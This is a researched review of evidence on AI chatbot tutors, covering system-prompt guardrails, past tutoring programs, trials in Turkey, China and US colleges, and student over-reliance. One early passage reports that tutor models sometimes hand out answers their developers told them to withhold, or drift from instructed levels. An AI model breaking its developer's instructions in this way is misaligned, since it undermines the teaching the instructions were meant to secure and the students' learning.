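# AI chatbots as tutors for students: learning gains, over-reliance and uneven explanations

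## What is an AI tutor, and how can anyone tell whether it teaches?

An AI tutor is a chatbot that a developer, school or teacher has configured for teaching. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a type of AI that learns from large amounts of text to produce replies. The same models power general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are not restricted to tutoring. Students use both kinds of chatbot to explain material, check their work and, often, do the work for them.

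The best-known AI tutor is probably Khanmigo, which the education nonprofit Khan Academy launched in 2023. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) say in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that such systems reach millions of students. It is much harder to establish whether those students know more than they would have without the tutor than to count them, and the answer depends on how the developer built the tutor and what researchers compare it with.

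### How a chatbot becomes a tutor

Building a tutor used to take years, because experts had to write every rule, hint and piece of subject knowledge by hand. Adak and colleagues point out that a developer can now make a fluent conversational tutor from a single prompt, a block of written instructions. Most products for schools add several layers to that.

An AI tutor is built on a language model that its makers trained to give correct and complete answers. Such answers are poorly suited to teaching. A student who types in 3x + 5 = 20 and asks for x will usually get x = 5, with all the working. A good human tutor would more likely ask what the student could do to both sides to get rid of the 5.

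The developer makes the model act as a tutor by writing instructions called a system prompt. The software puts this text in front of the conversation each time the model produces a reply, and the student normally never sees it. The instructions may set the subject and grade level, require the model to ask for the student's own attempt first, and forbid finished answers. Instructions or software that make a tutor give hints and questions instead of solutions are called guardrails. Many developers ask for Socratic tutoring, which guides a student to the answer through questions, or for scaffolding, which breaks a task into steps the student can manage and withdraws the help as the student improves.

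Instructions only partly control what an AI tutor says. The model produces each reply from both the instructions and the student's messages, so a student who keeps pressing can sometimes get an answer the model was told to withhold. Adak and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the model gives the answer away without being pressed, because its training favoured helpfulness. They also cite a test of AI Spanish tutors that were prompted to stay at a given proficiency level but drifted away from it over long conversations.

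A developer can also put a worked solution or a teacher's notes on common mistakes in the hidden instructions, so that the model does not have to solve the problem itself before commenting on a student's attempt. For a whole course, developers usually use retrieval, in which software searches the textbook or lecture notes for passages relevant to the student's question and adds them to the model's input. This keeps the tutor closer to the methods and notation of the class, but the model may still use the passages incorrectly.

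The software around the model decides when the tutor interacts with the student. It can wait for the student to press a help button, open the chat only after a first attempt, or start a conversation when the student seems stuck. It can also limit the number of hints, or hold back the next topic until the student has answered several questions correctly in a row. Two products that use the same model and nearly the same instructions may therefore feel different to a student.

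Some tutors also keep a running estimate of what each student knows. An older technique, knowledge tracing, updates the estimated mastery of each skill after every right or wrong answer. Newer systems try to infer the same information from free conversation, which is harder. Of 88 papers on LLM tutoring that Adak and colleagues coded, only 20 described an explicit model of the learner, and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next. An LLM given information about the student may still not adapt to it. In one benchmark they cite, LLMs' replies varied little with the student's errors, even at points where teaching should adapt.

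A developer with more resources can retrain the model for teaching, as in 15 of the 88 papers. Retraining involves trade-offs. In one experiment with simulated students (AI models that play the student), rewarding a tutor for quick solutions made it give away more answers, while stricter teaching rules lowered the share of problems that the students finished. Another team found that a model's factual accuracy and reasoning got worse after they trained it on conversations between students and tutors.

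### Older tutoring programs and what they achieved

Computers tutored students for half a century before chatbots. The first programs, from the 1960s, showed short prewritten blocks of text, asked questions and marked the answers. A second generation, intelligent tutoring systems, began to appear in the 1970s and 1980s. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) describes them as having a model of the subject as an expert understands it, a model of what the student currently knows, and a component that chose the next teaching move. They also gave step-by-step help during a problem, while the earlier programs commented only at the end.

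Cognitive Tutor, the most widely used of them, teaches mathematics in this way. Its designers worked out in advance how students think through algebra problems, including the ways they go wrong, so that the program can follow a student's steps and offer a matching hint. AutoTutor, which researchers in Memphis started in 1997, was closer to a modern chatbot because it held a typed or spoken conversation. For each question, its designers listed the sentences a good answer should contain and the likely misconceptions, and the program compared the student's words with both lists by statistical matching. If something was missing, it first asked for more, then gave a hint, then prompted for a specific word, and finally stated the point itself. It handled students' own questions poorly, often with a stock reply that it could not answer just now, and students soon stopped asking.

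An LLM tutor has roughly the opposite strengths. It can respond to nearly anything a student types, however the student words it. But no teacher has checked its hints beforehand, because it generates each one when the student asks.

Researchers measure the effect of an AI tutor in standard deviations (SD), which describe how spread out scores are. They subtract the average score of students who did not have the tool from the average of those who did, then divide by the SD. On a test with an average of 60 points and an SD of 15, a gain of 0.26 SD is about 4 points. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. A loss of 0.37 SD is between 5 and 6 points and moves the same student down to about the 36th percentile.

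Effects of this size matter more than they may seem to. Most educational programs produce effects of 0.1 SD or less, according to a 2020 review by Matthew Kraft of Brown University. American pupils in the upper elementary grades gain about 0.3 to 0.4 SD in reading over a school year.

Kulik and Fletcher gathered 50 controlled evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems and found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations (SD), enough to raise an average student to the 75th percentile. Results varied widely. Gains with AutoTutor were only 0.17 and 0.21 SD in two studies of computer literacy lessons, but 0.78 SD in a small study of college physics. Early evaluations of Cognitive Tutor reported a gain of a full SD. Later ones that relied on standardized tests alone ranged from a loss of 0.19 SD to a gain of 0.40 SD, while an evaluation in Oklahoma that used a locally written test found a gain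 of 0.74 SD.

The most demanding test of Cognitive Tutor was a randomized trial, a study that assigns students, teachers or schools by chance to get the tool or not. The RAND Corporation ran it in 54 high schools and 68 middle schools, according to *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, from IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education. The program made no significant difference in the first year. In the second year, with new students, high schools that used it scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, equivalent to moving a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. This may be because teachers by then had a year's experience with the program.

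### Bloom's two-sigma claim

Much of the hope for AI tutors goes back to a 1984 essay, "The 2 Sigma Problem", by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Bloom wrote that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations (the "2 sigma" of the title), enough to lift an average student above 98 percent of an ordinary class. Since no society could afford a human tutor for every child, he challenged researchers to find something cheaper that worked as well. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, took up that challenge in a 2023 talk promoting Khanmigo, "The Two Sigma Solution".

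Paul von Hippel of the University of Texas reexamined the original evidence in Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024). The famous graph in Bloom's essay was a hand-drawn illustration, and the two-SD figure was based on the dissertations of two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. In small but careful experiments, they randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to ordinary class teaching, tutoring, or mastery learning, in which a whole class gets quizzes, corrections and second quizzes. After three weeks, the tutored children were two SD ahead of the ordinary classes.

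But those children got more than tutoring. Anyone who scored under 80 percent on a unit quiz (90 percent in Burke's study) received corrections and then another quiz, while the ordinary classes got neither. The tutors had special training, and Burke reports that their pupils had about an hour more instruction a week. The mastery-learning group, which had the extra quizzes but no tutor, finished about 1.1 SD ahead of the ordinary classes, so quizzes and feedback could account for roughly half of the famous effect.

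The test mattered too, because the children studied probability or map-making, topics new to them, and sat a test on exactly that material. Such tests can inflate a result. A 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies had already found gains of 0.84 SD on tests that the researchers wrote themselves and 0.27 SD on broad standardized ones. A gain of two SD is possible, but it is a very poor forecast for an ordinary school subject. Kulik and Fletcher report gains of 1.97 and 3.18 SD from a computer tutor that trained US Navy technicians full-time for weeks, again on tests close to the course.

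Later reviews of human tutoring have found much smaller gains. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2024), in *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, pooled 89 randomized trials and found an average gain of 0.288 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, found a higher average of 0.42 SD across 265 trials, but larger programs had smaller gains. Among U.S. programs evaluated with outside standardized tests, the average gain was 0.21 SD in those with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD in those with 1,000 or more.

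Kraft and colleagues found that larger programs assigned more students to each tutor and held fewer sessions, and they suspect that these programs also enroll students who would benefit less. Part of the decline in effect size may come from measuring gains in standard deviations (SDs). Small studies often recruit students of similar ability, whose scores vary less, so the same gain in points is larger when measured in SDs. A four-point gain is 0.27 SD when the SD is 15 and 0.4 SD when it is 10.

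For an AI tutor that a school district gives to thousands of students, 0.16 to 0.21 SD is therefore a fairer benchmark than two SD, and probably fairer than 0.3. Chatbots avoid the shortage of human tutors, but students often don't open them, so the design of the trials matters.

### How a trial measures learning

If a school offers an AI tutor, comparing the students who use it with those who don't reveals little about whether it teaches. The users may have been more motivated or further behind to begin with, and either difference could produce a gap in scores. Random assignment solves this by spreading motivated and struggling students about evenly across the groups. Where random assignment is impractical, researchers use quasi-experiments, which look for a comparison group that was similar at the start.

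A randomized trial can measure several things, including the effect of access, which is the average difference made by offering a tool, counting students who never use it. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.30 SD for students who use it and does nothing for the rest. If a fifth of the students use it, the effect of access is 0.06 SD. A school can use that number to estimate what it would gain from buying the tool, but it is a poor measure of how much the tutor helps students who use it. Loeb and Robinson note in *Tutoring*, a handbook chapter, that the distinction between offering and using hardly mattered in early studies of human tutoring, where nearly every student who had a place took part. It matters a great deal for AI tutoring, where take-up is often much lower.

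The choice of test can reverse a result. Homework done with a chatbot reflects the abilities of both the student and the chatbot, so it is no surprise when it improves. To find out what the student has learned, researchers need a test taken without AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found that AI tools raised performance in mathematics practice, programming and writing while students had them, but had mixed effects on work done without them. Students' impressions are also an unreliable guide, since students often report a better experience with AI in studies where it does not increase their learning.

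A delayed test is stronger evidence of learning than a test at the end of the session, because students may forget an explanation within a fortnight. A transfer test, which uses problems of a kind the student has not practised, is stronger still. A student who can solve 3x + 5 = 20 after ten similar equations may still fail to set up an equation from a word problem about train tickets.

The measured gain also depends on what the comparison group was doing. Kulik and Fletcher cite a review of intelligent tutoring systems in colleges in which students with the software scored 0.86 SD higher than students who had no instruction, 0.37 SD higher than students in conventional teaching, and 0.25 SD lower than students with a human tutor. All three comparisons involved the same general type of software. A headline that an AI tutor "works" therefore means little unless we know whether the comparison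 group had a teacher, a textbook, a search engine or nothing.

### How much evidence there is

Few studies meet these standards. Fesler and colleagues reviewed a repository that held more than 800 papers on AI in schools in October 2025 and found 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 tested a student-facing tool in an American school. Many studied adults or university students, and some consisted of a single 20-minute session.

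In a November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues screened another 868 papers, first with an LLM and then by hand. Of these, 201 were randomized trials or quasi-experiments, and 32 passed, raising the total from 20 to 52. Forty-two of the 52 papers concern tools for students and 12 concern tools for teachers (two papers cover both). Five of the 28 new studies of student tools took place in American schools. Most of the others tested college students, often in science or programming, so a middle-school English teacher will find little that applies directly.

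Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is generally more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces the work for them, but that neither use has consistent effects. Some studies tested students again after three days to a week, and one waited 45 days, but the reviewers found no evidence yet that shows whether gains last over the long term.

Adak and colleagues reviewed work on tutor design up to the end of August 2026 and ranked each of their 88 papers by the strongest claim about learners that it could support. Twelve papers supported at most a claim about a component of the system, and 49 a claim about the teaching quality of the replies, as judged by human raters or other AI models. Another 17 showed an effect on what happened during the task. Nine measured what people had learned, and one more passed a strict test of transfer or delayed retention.

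Many of the papers never set out to measure learning, so these figures are not failure rates. The total is smaller than Stanford's because Adak and colleagues counted conversational tutoring systems, while Stanford included general-purpose chatbots, essay feedback and study apps. Still, of the 62 papers that described an explicit teaching strategy, only 10 checked whether anyone learned more. Adak and colleagues answer the question in their title with a conditional yes. LLM tutors can teach, and the result depends on how the teaching is structured, how far students engage, what the alternative is and when the test takes place.

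Another limit is that most trials tested models from 2023 to 2025, which are well behind the chatbots that students use in December 2026. Of the student-facing studies in the Stanford tables, 15 give a numbered OpenAI model: four used GPT-3.5, four GPT-4, five GPT-4o and two GPT-5. Findings about wrong explanations will probably become outdated fastest, since newer models make fewer mistakes in school subjects. Findings about students who let the chatbot do the work may stay relevant longer, because stronger models also do homework more reliably.

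## Do students learn less when they use an ordinary chatbot for schoolwork?

Students often learn less with an ordinary chatbot, though the size of the loss is uncertain and some students gain. The strongest evidence of harm comes from mathematics classes in Turkey and the exam records of one county in China. Laboratory results are better. In one experiment, American undergraduates learned more with ChatGPT than without it, and in others students did equally well with or without a chatbot.

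### A trial in Turkish mathematics classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty ninth- to eleventh-grade classes at a large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. The trial's four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

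In each session, the teacher lectured and solved examples on the board, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. The groups differed only in how they practised. The first used textbooks and class notes. The second had laptops with GPT Base, which looked and behaved much like ChatGPT and had only a brief instruction to act as a mathematics tutor. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had hidden instructions, written by teachers, to give hints one step at a time. Teachers also supplied the correct solutions so that it would not generate its own.

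During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group, and the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower. These are percentages of the textbook group's average, so if that group had averaged 60 points on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

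Students with GPT Base may have learned less because most of them simply asked it for the answer, according to the chat logs in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026). It gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time, and many students copied its answers, mistakes included. Students with GPT Tutor could not get answers to copy, so they made their own attempts and asked for help with them.

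Both groups overestimated how much they had learned. Students with GPT Base believed they had learned as much as the others. Those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better than the textbook group, although their exam scores were no higher. Students in either group would therefore have seen no reason to change how they worked. A teacher who saw only the practice sheets would also have been misled, because the guardrails more than doubled practice scores but did not raise exam scores.

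Unlike most studies of chatbots, the trial counted both practice and exam toward students' grades and had independent graders mark the papers with a standard rubric. But it covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were still new. The exam also came minutes after the practice, so it measured what students had picked up in that session, and it is unclear whether they would have closed the gap by revising before a final. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the team had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions, so the lack of gain from GPT Tutor is weak evidence about what a better tutor could do.

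### Exam records from a Chinese county

The Turkish students used a chatbot in four lessons with a teacher in the room. Most students use one at home, for months, without supervision. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied that kind of use in a county of more than a million people in central China. The local education bureau gave them 30 months of records up to June 2025, including results from monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects and scores for weekly homework. Students collected and submitted their homework on a digital platform, so the records also show how long each assignment took.

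In late June 2025, the bureau surveyed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 and asked them in which month they had first used AI. Teachers told the students to look up their registration date in the app. About 80 percent had already started, mostly with Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The study counts anyone who had started as a user, whether for homework or something else, so its averages cover both light and heavy users.

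Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so Strömberg and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group's scores changed. Suppose that students who began using AI in March averaged 100 in February and 82 in September, while students who never used it went from 100 to 99. The first group lost 18 points and the second lost 1, so the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 17 points. The researchers made this comparison for each starting month and averaged the results.

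The subtraction removes whatever affects both groups, such as a harder exam, and any fixed difference between them. It cannot remove the effect of something else that happens only to the users at about the time they start. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* points out that the causal claim assumes both groups would have progressed alike without AI. Records from the ten months before the users started support that assumption, since the two groups followed parallel trends and their average exam scores differed by about 0.2 percent.

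After that the two groups separated. Six to ten months after starting, users scored 18 percent higher on homework and finished an assignment in about 45 minutes, down from 64, but they scored 20 percent lower on monthly exams. Strömberg and colleagues rescaled all scores so that 100 is the average among students who had not yet started using AI. The drop is therefore 20 percent of that average, or 14 marks on an exam where the average is 70.

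The same loss comes to 1.4 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. That figure exaggerates the effect because it is based on an average over seven to nine subjects. Good and bad results partly cancel out in an average, so it varies less between students than a mark in one subject, and dividing by a smaller SD gives a bigger number. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22 percent, or 0.84 SD, which would move the same student to about the 20th percentile. That is still twice the size of the average gain that Kraft and colleagues found for human tutoring.

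The study also covers the two entrance exams that decide which high school or college a Chinese student attends. Losses on these exams built up more slowly, probably because they cover several years of material, much of it taught before the student had a chatbot. The average loss was about 7 percent among all users, but among students who had started at least two years earlier it was 24 percent on the high-school exam and 18 percent on the college exam. The method is weaker for these exams because each student takes them once and the researchers had to use an ordinary monthly exam as the starting point.

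Most of the loss was among students who seem to have had the chatbot do their homework. Students without AI rarely finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, but 81 percent of those who had used AI for more than five months did. These faster students scored about as well on homework as chatbots are known to score on similar questions, and they did very badly in exams. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment got higher homework scores than non-users who took as long, and about the same exam scores. They had not been better students beforehand.

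Losses also rose with use. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5 percent, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30 percent. The loss averaged 27 percent in the social sciences and was smallest in Chinese, at 9 percent. The top third of students lost 24 percent, and the bottom third lost 16 percent.

Strömberg and colleagues suggest why the decline caused no outcry in the county. Most students had started using AI recently, so by the researchers' estimate it had lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4 percent by June 2024 and 9.9 percent by June 2025. Each teacher also sees only one subject, and a drop of a fifth over six months in a single subject is familiar to teachers because it occurs in about 4 percent of the monthly records of students who do not use AI.

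The main criticism is that other changes in the students' lives may have contributed to the decline. Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's Human Capital Project, calls the effect "extraordinarily large" in the bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. In parts of China, many parents leave their children with relatives and move away for work, and those children fall behind at school. If some of these children also started using a chatbot when their parents left, the method would attribute their whole decline to AI.

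Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events would also affect students who don't use AI, and only five of those students in the whole sample saw their average fall by a fifth within six months. Demombynes accepts that other shocks can't fully explain the result and thinks they probably played a very minor part. The shocks could still have made the estimate somewhat larger.

The start dates are a more serious problem. To see whether the effect had changed over time, Strömberg and colleagues followed a group of students who said they had begun using generative AI in October 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and Doubao in August 2023. Few schoolchildren in a Chinese county could have had a chatbot able to do their homework in autumn 2022, yet the estimated loss for this group was already around 25 percent in early 2023.

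The researchers argue that if students reported too early a start date, the effect would only seem to build up more slowly. That does not explain a large loss when the tools were hardly available. The two-year figures for the entrance exams have the same problem, because they rest on students who reported starting by June 2023.

Some of the background records also look doubtful. About three quarters of the families are recorded as having incomes below 1,000 yuan a month (roughly $140), in a county where yearly output per person is close to $6,000. The main estimates don't use the income data, but these figures are a reason to be careful with the rest of the records.

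The evidence that chatbot use lowers scores is stronger than the evidence for how much it lowers them. Scores fell more among heavier users. Users' scores also fell by about 23 percent on county-wide exams, where students at different schools answered the same questions, so the loss does not come from individual teachers changing their tests. The loss five months after students started using chatbots shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025, although chatbots had become much better at homework by then. Strömberg and colleagues suspect that students or teachers were adapting.

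### Experiments that found a gain or no difference

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result for 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. In the spring of 2025, each student came to a computer lab and received one of three topics that most of them knew little about: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. They had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in randomly chosen labs could use AI through a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, and the others had Google, Wikipedia and the college library. Both groups started from the same short introductory text.

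Everyone then took a five-question test without AI. A week later they came back, not knowing there would be more tests, and answered ten new questions and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

On the first test, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the other group, which got 56.3 percent right. After a week the difference was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. These differences measure the effect of having access to ChatGPT, and only about 70 percent of the students with access used it. Among those who did, the estimated gains were about 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD after a week. The AI group's second essays, which AI could not have written, were 0.24 SD better than the other group's.

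The first of these results is probably too high. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, for example by looking up answers. Without the students who later admitted this, the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking accounts for 17 to 22 percent of the gain. Nobody reported cheating on the test a week later, so cheating is less likely to have inflated the second result, but that result is also less certain. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up by chance about 7 times in 100.

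The essay results changed more between versions of the paper than the test results did. In a July 2026 version, Contractor and Reyes reported that essays changed little while students had AI and improved only a week later. In the October version, they reported that the first essays were 0.34 SD better. The gain on the first test rose only from 0.27 to 0.28 SD.

Contractor and Reyes explain the gain with a simple model of how students split their effort. Some of it goes into research, meaning reading and searching, and the rest goes into the essay itself. Students learn from both activities, and the writing also earns them the reward. A chatbot that explains things makes research more productive, so the student learns more and has more reason to do it. A chatbot that writes the essay removes the reward for the student's own work, so the student puts less effort into both activities and learns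 less. The overall effect depends on which use is more common, and at Middlebury most students used the chatbot for explanations.

An assistant read the chat logs to sort the students. Of those who used ChatGPT, 61 percent only worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 9 percent only had it do the work, and 27 percent did both. The three groups scored similarly on the first test, and all scored higher than students without AI. A week later, the students who had asked for explanations were still 0.24 SD ahead of the group without AI, while those who had ChatGPT write for them were 0.24 SD behind. Their essays had been 1.5 SD better than the comparison group's while they had ChatGPT, but that advantage disappeared entirely.

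This fits the Chinese pattern, but the evidence is weak. The 9 percent were seven students, and their 0.24 SD deficit could easily be chance. More importantly, the students chose how to use the chatbot. Five of the seven were men, compared with about a quarter of those who asked for explanations, and the two groups may have differed in other ways that affect memory, such as interest in the topic.

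Middlebury students who had worked without AI misjudged its effect, as the Turkish students had. They guessed that it would have raised their score a week later by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3 points, close to the actual effect.

A larger experiment found no effect on average. In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), 572 participants studied a new topic with only a web browser, with AI, or with AI and guidance on using it, then took an exam without AI. Those with AI attempted fewer practice questions but did no worse on the exam.

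Women with high grades gained most from guided AI, while the effects on men and on students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative. Participants who pasted the practice questions into the chatbot completed more of them but did worse on the exam. This last comparison, like the one at Middlebury, is between people who chose different ways of working, and Franco and colleagues call it only suggestive.

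*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) also found no overall effect of LLMs on learning in two laboratory experiments, though further analysis indicated that the effect depended on how students used them. In a semester-long comparison described in UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*, the economist Christian Rojas taught the same course to two classes. He encouraged one to use tools such as ChatGPT under structured guidance and barred the other from using AI. The AI class was more engaged and more confident, but exam scores were the same. With classes of 29 and 28 students, the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss.

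At least one trial with university students found harm. Barcaui had business undergraduates in Brazil study AI concepts, some with unrestricted ChatGPT and some without, and tested them about 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored 11 percentage points lower (0.68 SD). *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026), a blog post about the trial, calls the trial clean but warns against applying the number to other subjects or other ways of using a chatbot.

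Averaging the results of such studies can mislead. A much-cited meta-analysis that reported large learning gains from ChatGPT was later retracted. A critic quoted by the National Education Policy Center says it pooled a great deal of very low-quality research from disreputable journals. Contractor and Reyes were more selective, pooling 14 randomized experiments that tested students without AI afterwards, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. But many of those experiments used AI tutors with built-in limits, so the figure does not show how an ordinary chatbot affects learning.

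### Why the studies disagree

Chatbot quality could explain some of the disagreement. GPT Base was wrong about half the time, and a student who copies wrong solutions may learn wrong methods. But a student who copies correct solutions also skips the practice, and the Chinese students did badly with tools that were much more accurate. In a test that Strömberg and colleagues cite, two Chinese models answered around 90 percent of school questions correctly.

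Study time explains more. At Middlebury, both groups worked for about 33 of the 35 minutes. Students who saved time on writing could not spend it on anything else, so they read and searched more. Contractor and Reyes say this is a reason not to expect the same gains in ordinary coursework, where students can spend the saved time as they like. In China, users did spend the saved time on other things, but those who worked for as long as non-users did not fall behind.

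Yet less study time cannot be the whole explanation. The Turkish students practised within a lesson of fixed length and still learned less. The Chinese students saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, 5 or 6 percent of their total study time, which seems too little to explain a loss of a fifth of the average exam mark. Strömberg and colleagues suspect that students who outsourced weekend homework outsourced weekday tasks too, and that students who skip practice get less out of the next lesson, so the losses accumulate.

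Supervision does not explain the differences between the studies' results well. The Turkish classrooms had a teacher and each Middlebury lab had two proctors, but students still asked the chatbot for finished work. More than a third of the Middlebury students who used ChatGPT had it do at least some of the writing. Supervision may help when it limits the use of AI or makes sure that students do their own practice. In China, the losses were smaller in the upper grades (17 percent) than in the lower ones (24 percent), and teachers there told the researchers that older students had more supervised work and tighter limits on AI.

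Students had something at stake in all three places. The Turkish students' practice and exam scores counted toward their grades, and at Middlebury every correct answer and every point for the essay earned a ticket in a draw for $100 prizes. Low effort on monthly exams that mattered little is unlikely to explain the Chinese students' losses, because early users lost about as much on the entrance exams, for which nearly everyone studies hard. All three settings rewarded students for the finished homework or essay, and a chatbot lets students earn that reward without learning. Strömberg and colleagues found that, among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores.

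Age could matter, since the clearest losses are among teenagers and the clearest gain is among undergraduates at a selective American college, whose average SAT score was 1386. In China, the younger students lost more. But older learners can also learn less with AI. Barcaui's students were undergraduates, and The Decoder reports an Anthropic study in which people who learned new programming skills with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later knowledge test.

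Results also differ for the strongest students. In China the best students lost the most, while in the experiment by Franco and colleagues the women with the best grades gained the most. The best Chinese students may have lost the most because they had been learning more from homework, and so gave up more by not doing it.

Duration affects the size of the effect more than its direction. Harm appeared within 90 minutes in Turkey, while in China it was small in the first month and took about six months to reach its full size. Strömberg and colleagues think this is because their students needed time to learn how to outsource homework with a general-purpose tool, whereas GPT Base was ready to use and already contained the practice problems. The Middlebury gain had shrunk by almost half after a week, though the two results are too imprecise to be sure that it shrank at all. Of these studies, only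 the Chinese one followed schoolchildren for more than a semester.

The losses also look closer as percentages than they are. Strömberg and colleagues consider their 22 percent loss in mathematics close to the 17 percent loss in Turkey. But Contractor and Reyes calculate that the two GPT groups in Turkey differed by only 0.18 SD on the exam. Since GPT Tutor students matched the textbook group, GPT Base probably lowered its users' scores by about that much. A loss of 0.18 SD takes a student from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd, while the loss in China takes the same student to the 20th. Months of unsupervised use could well do more damage than a single practice session, but part of the gap may be due to possible problems with the Chinese data.

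How well a chatbot does also depends on what it is compared with. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) compared reading a text with an LLM to taking notes on it, which is a demanding way to study. The study took place in secondary schools, and students decided how long to spend. According to Contractor and Reyes, students who had to take notes while they used the LLM scored 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher on a later test than students who used it without that requirement. Both groups had the LLM, so the gain came from the notes. A chatbot looks better against a weaker alternative. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that university students with an AI tutor learned more than students who had only a textbook.

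The kind of work that the chatbot replaced probably explains more of the disagreement than any of these differences. In Turkey the teacher had just explained the method and solved examples on the board. The students still needed practice, but GPT Base did it for them. At Middlebury nobody had taught the topic, so students had to learn what blockchain or CRISPR was from a short text and a web search, and a chatbot that answers questions is useful for that. This agrees with the Stanford review by Walker and colleagues, who found that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces their work. Homework in China is mostly practice on lessons already taught, like the Turkish problems.

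Some experiments suggest that students learn more when they use AI for help instead of answers. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers gave everyone the same AI tool and randomly steered some learners toward using it for help, through instructions, hints or a requirement to take notes. Because the steering was random, the results don't depend on which students choose to ask for explanations. In four of the six experiments, the learners who were steered toward help did better on a later test. In the other two, guidance from Franco and colleagues reduced the pasting of questions but didn't raise exam scores, and users of a tutor with scaffolding learned no more than users of ChatGPT.

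## Why do students come to over-rely on a chatbot, and can it be prevented?

Students come to over-rely on a chatbot because an answer saves effort at once, while the lost practice hurts them only later, in an exam or the next course. Many notice that they are losing practice and carry on. Over-reliance means using AI in a way that replaces the thinking, checking or practice that learning needs. Researchers use the word for several habits, such as handing over the work, losing track of how much one understands, or giving up sooner once the chatbot is gone. Each habit can occur without the others, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest. Over-reliance can be prevented up to a point. Some remedies have changed how students ask for help, but there is much less evidence that students then learn more.

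### Handing over the work

Students over-relied on tutoring software before they had chatbots. Intelligent tutoring systems such as Cognitive Tutor gave hints on request, each more specific than the one before, until the last practically stated the answer. Many students clicked straight through to the last hint. Researchers called this hint abuse, or gaming the system, and some tried to stop it by teaching students when to ask for help. But in a 2007 paper quoted in LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle*, Ido Roll and colleagues suggested that students may already know how to use help well and still prefer a correct answer now to a vague benefit later.

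*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, reports a trial with chess players that supports that suggestion. For 12 weeks, 216 members of chess clubs played training games at home against a chess program set to their level. All had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the software alerted every player when a position contained an especially good move, without revealing the move. If the player missed it, the software showed and explained it. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

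*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis's article in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30 percent, while players without the button improved by 64 percent. These are percentage gains in performance, so they can't be compared directly with effects that other trials report in standard deviations. Players with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the twelfth. They also played 24 percent fewer games than the other group, and many said that using the button made them feel they had achieved less.

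Some players knew that the tip button was hurting their learning. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* quotes one as saying, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) notes that when the button group were asked what kind of training they would choose in future, the largest share, 40 percent, chose no tips at all. A player who always acted on their long-term interests could have ignored the button and done as well as the other group, so the result is hard to explain without a problem of self-control.

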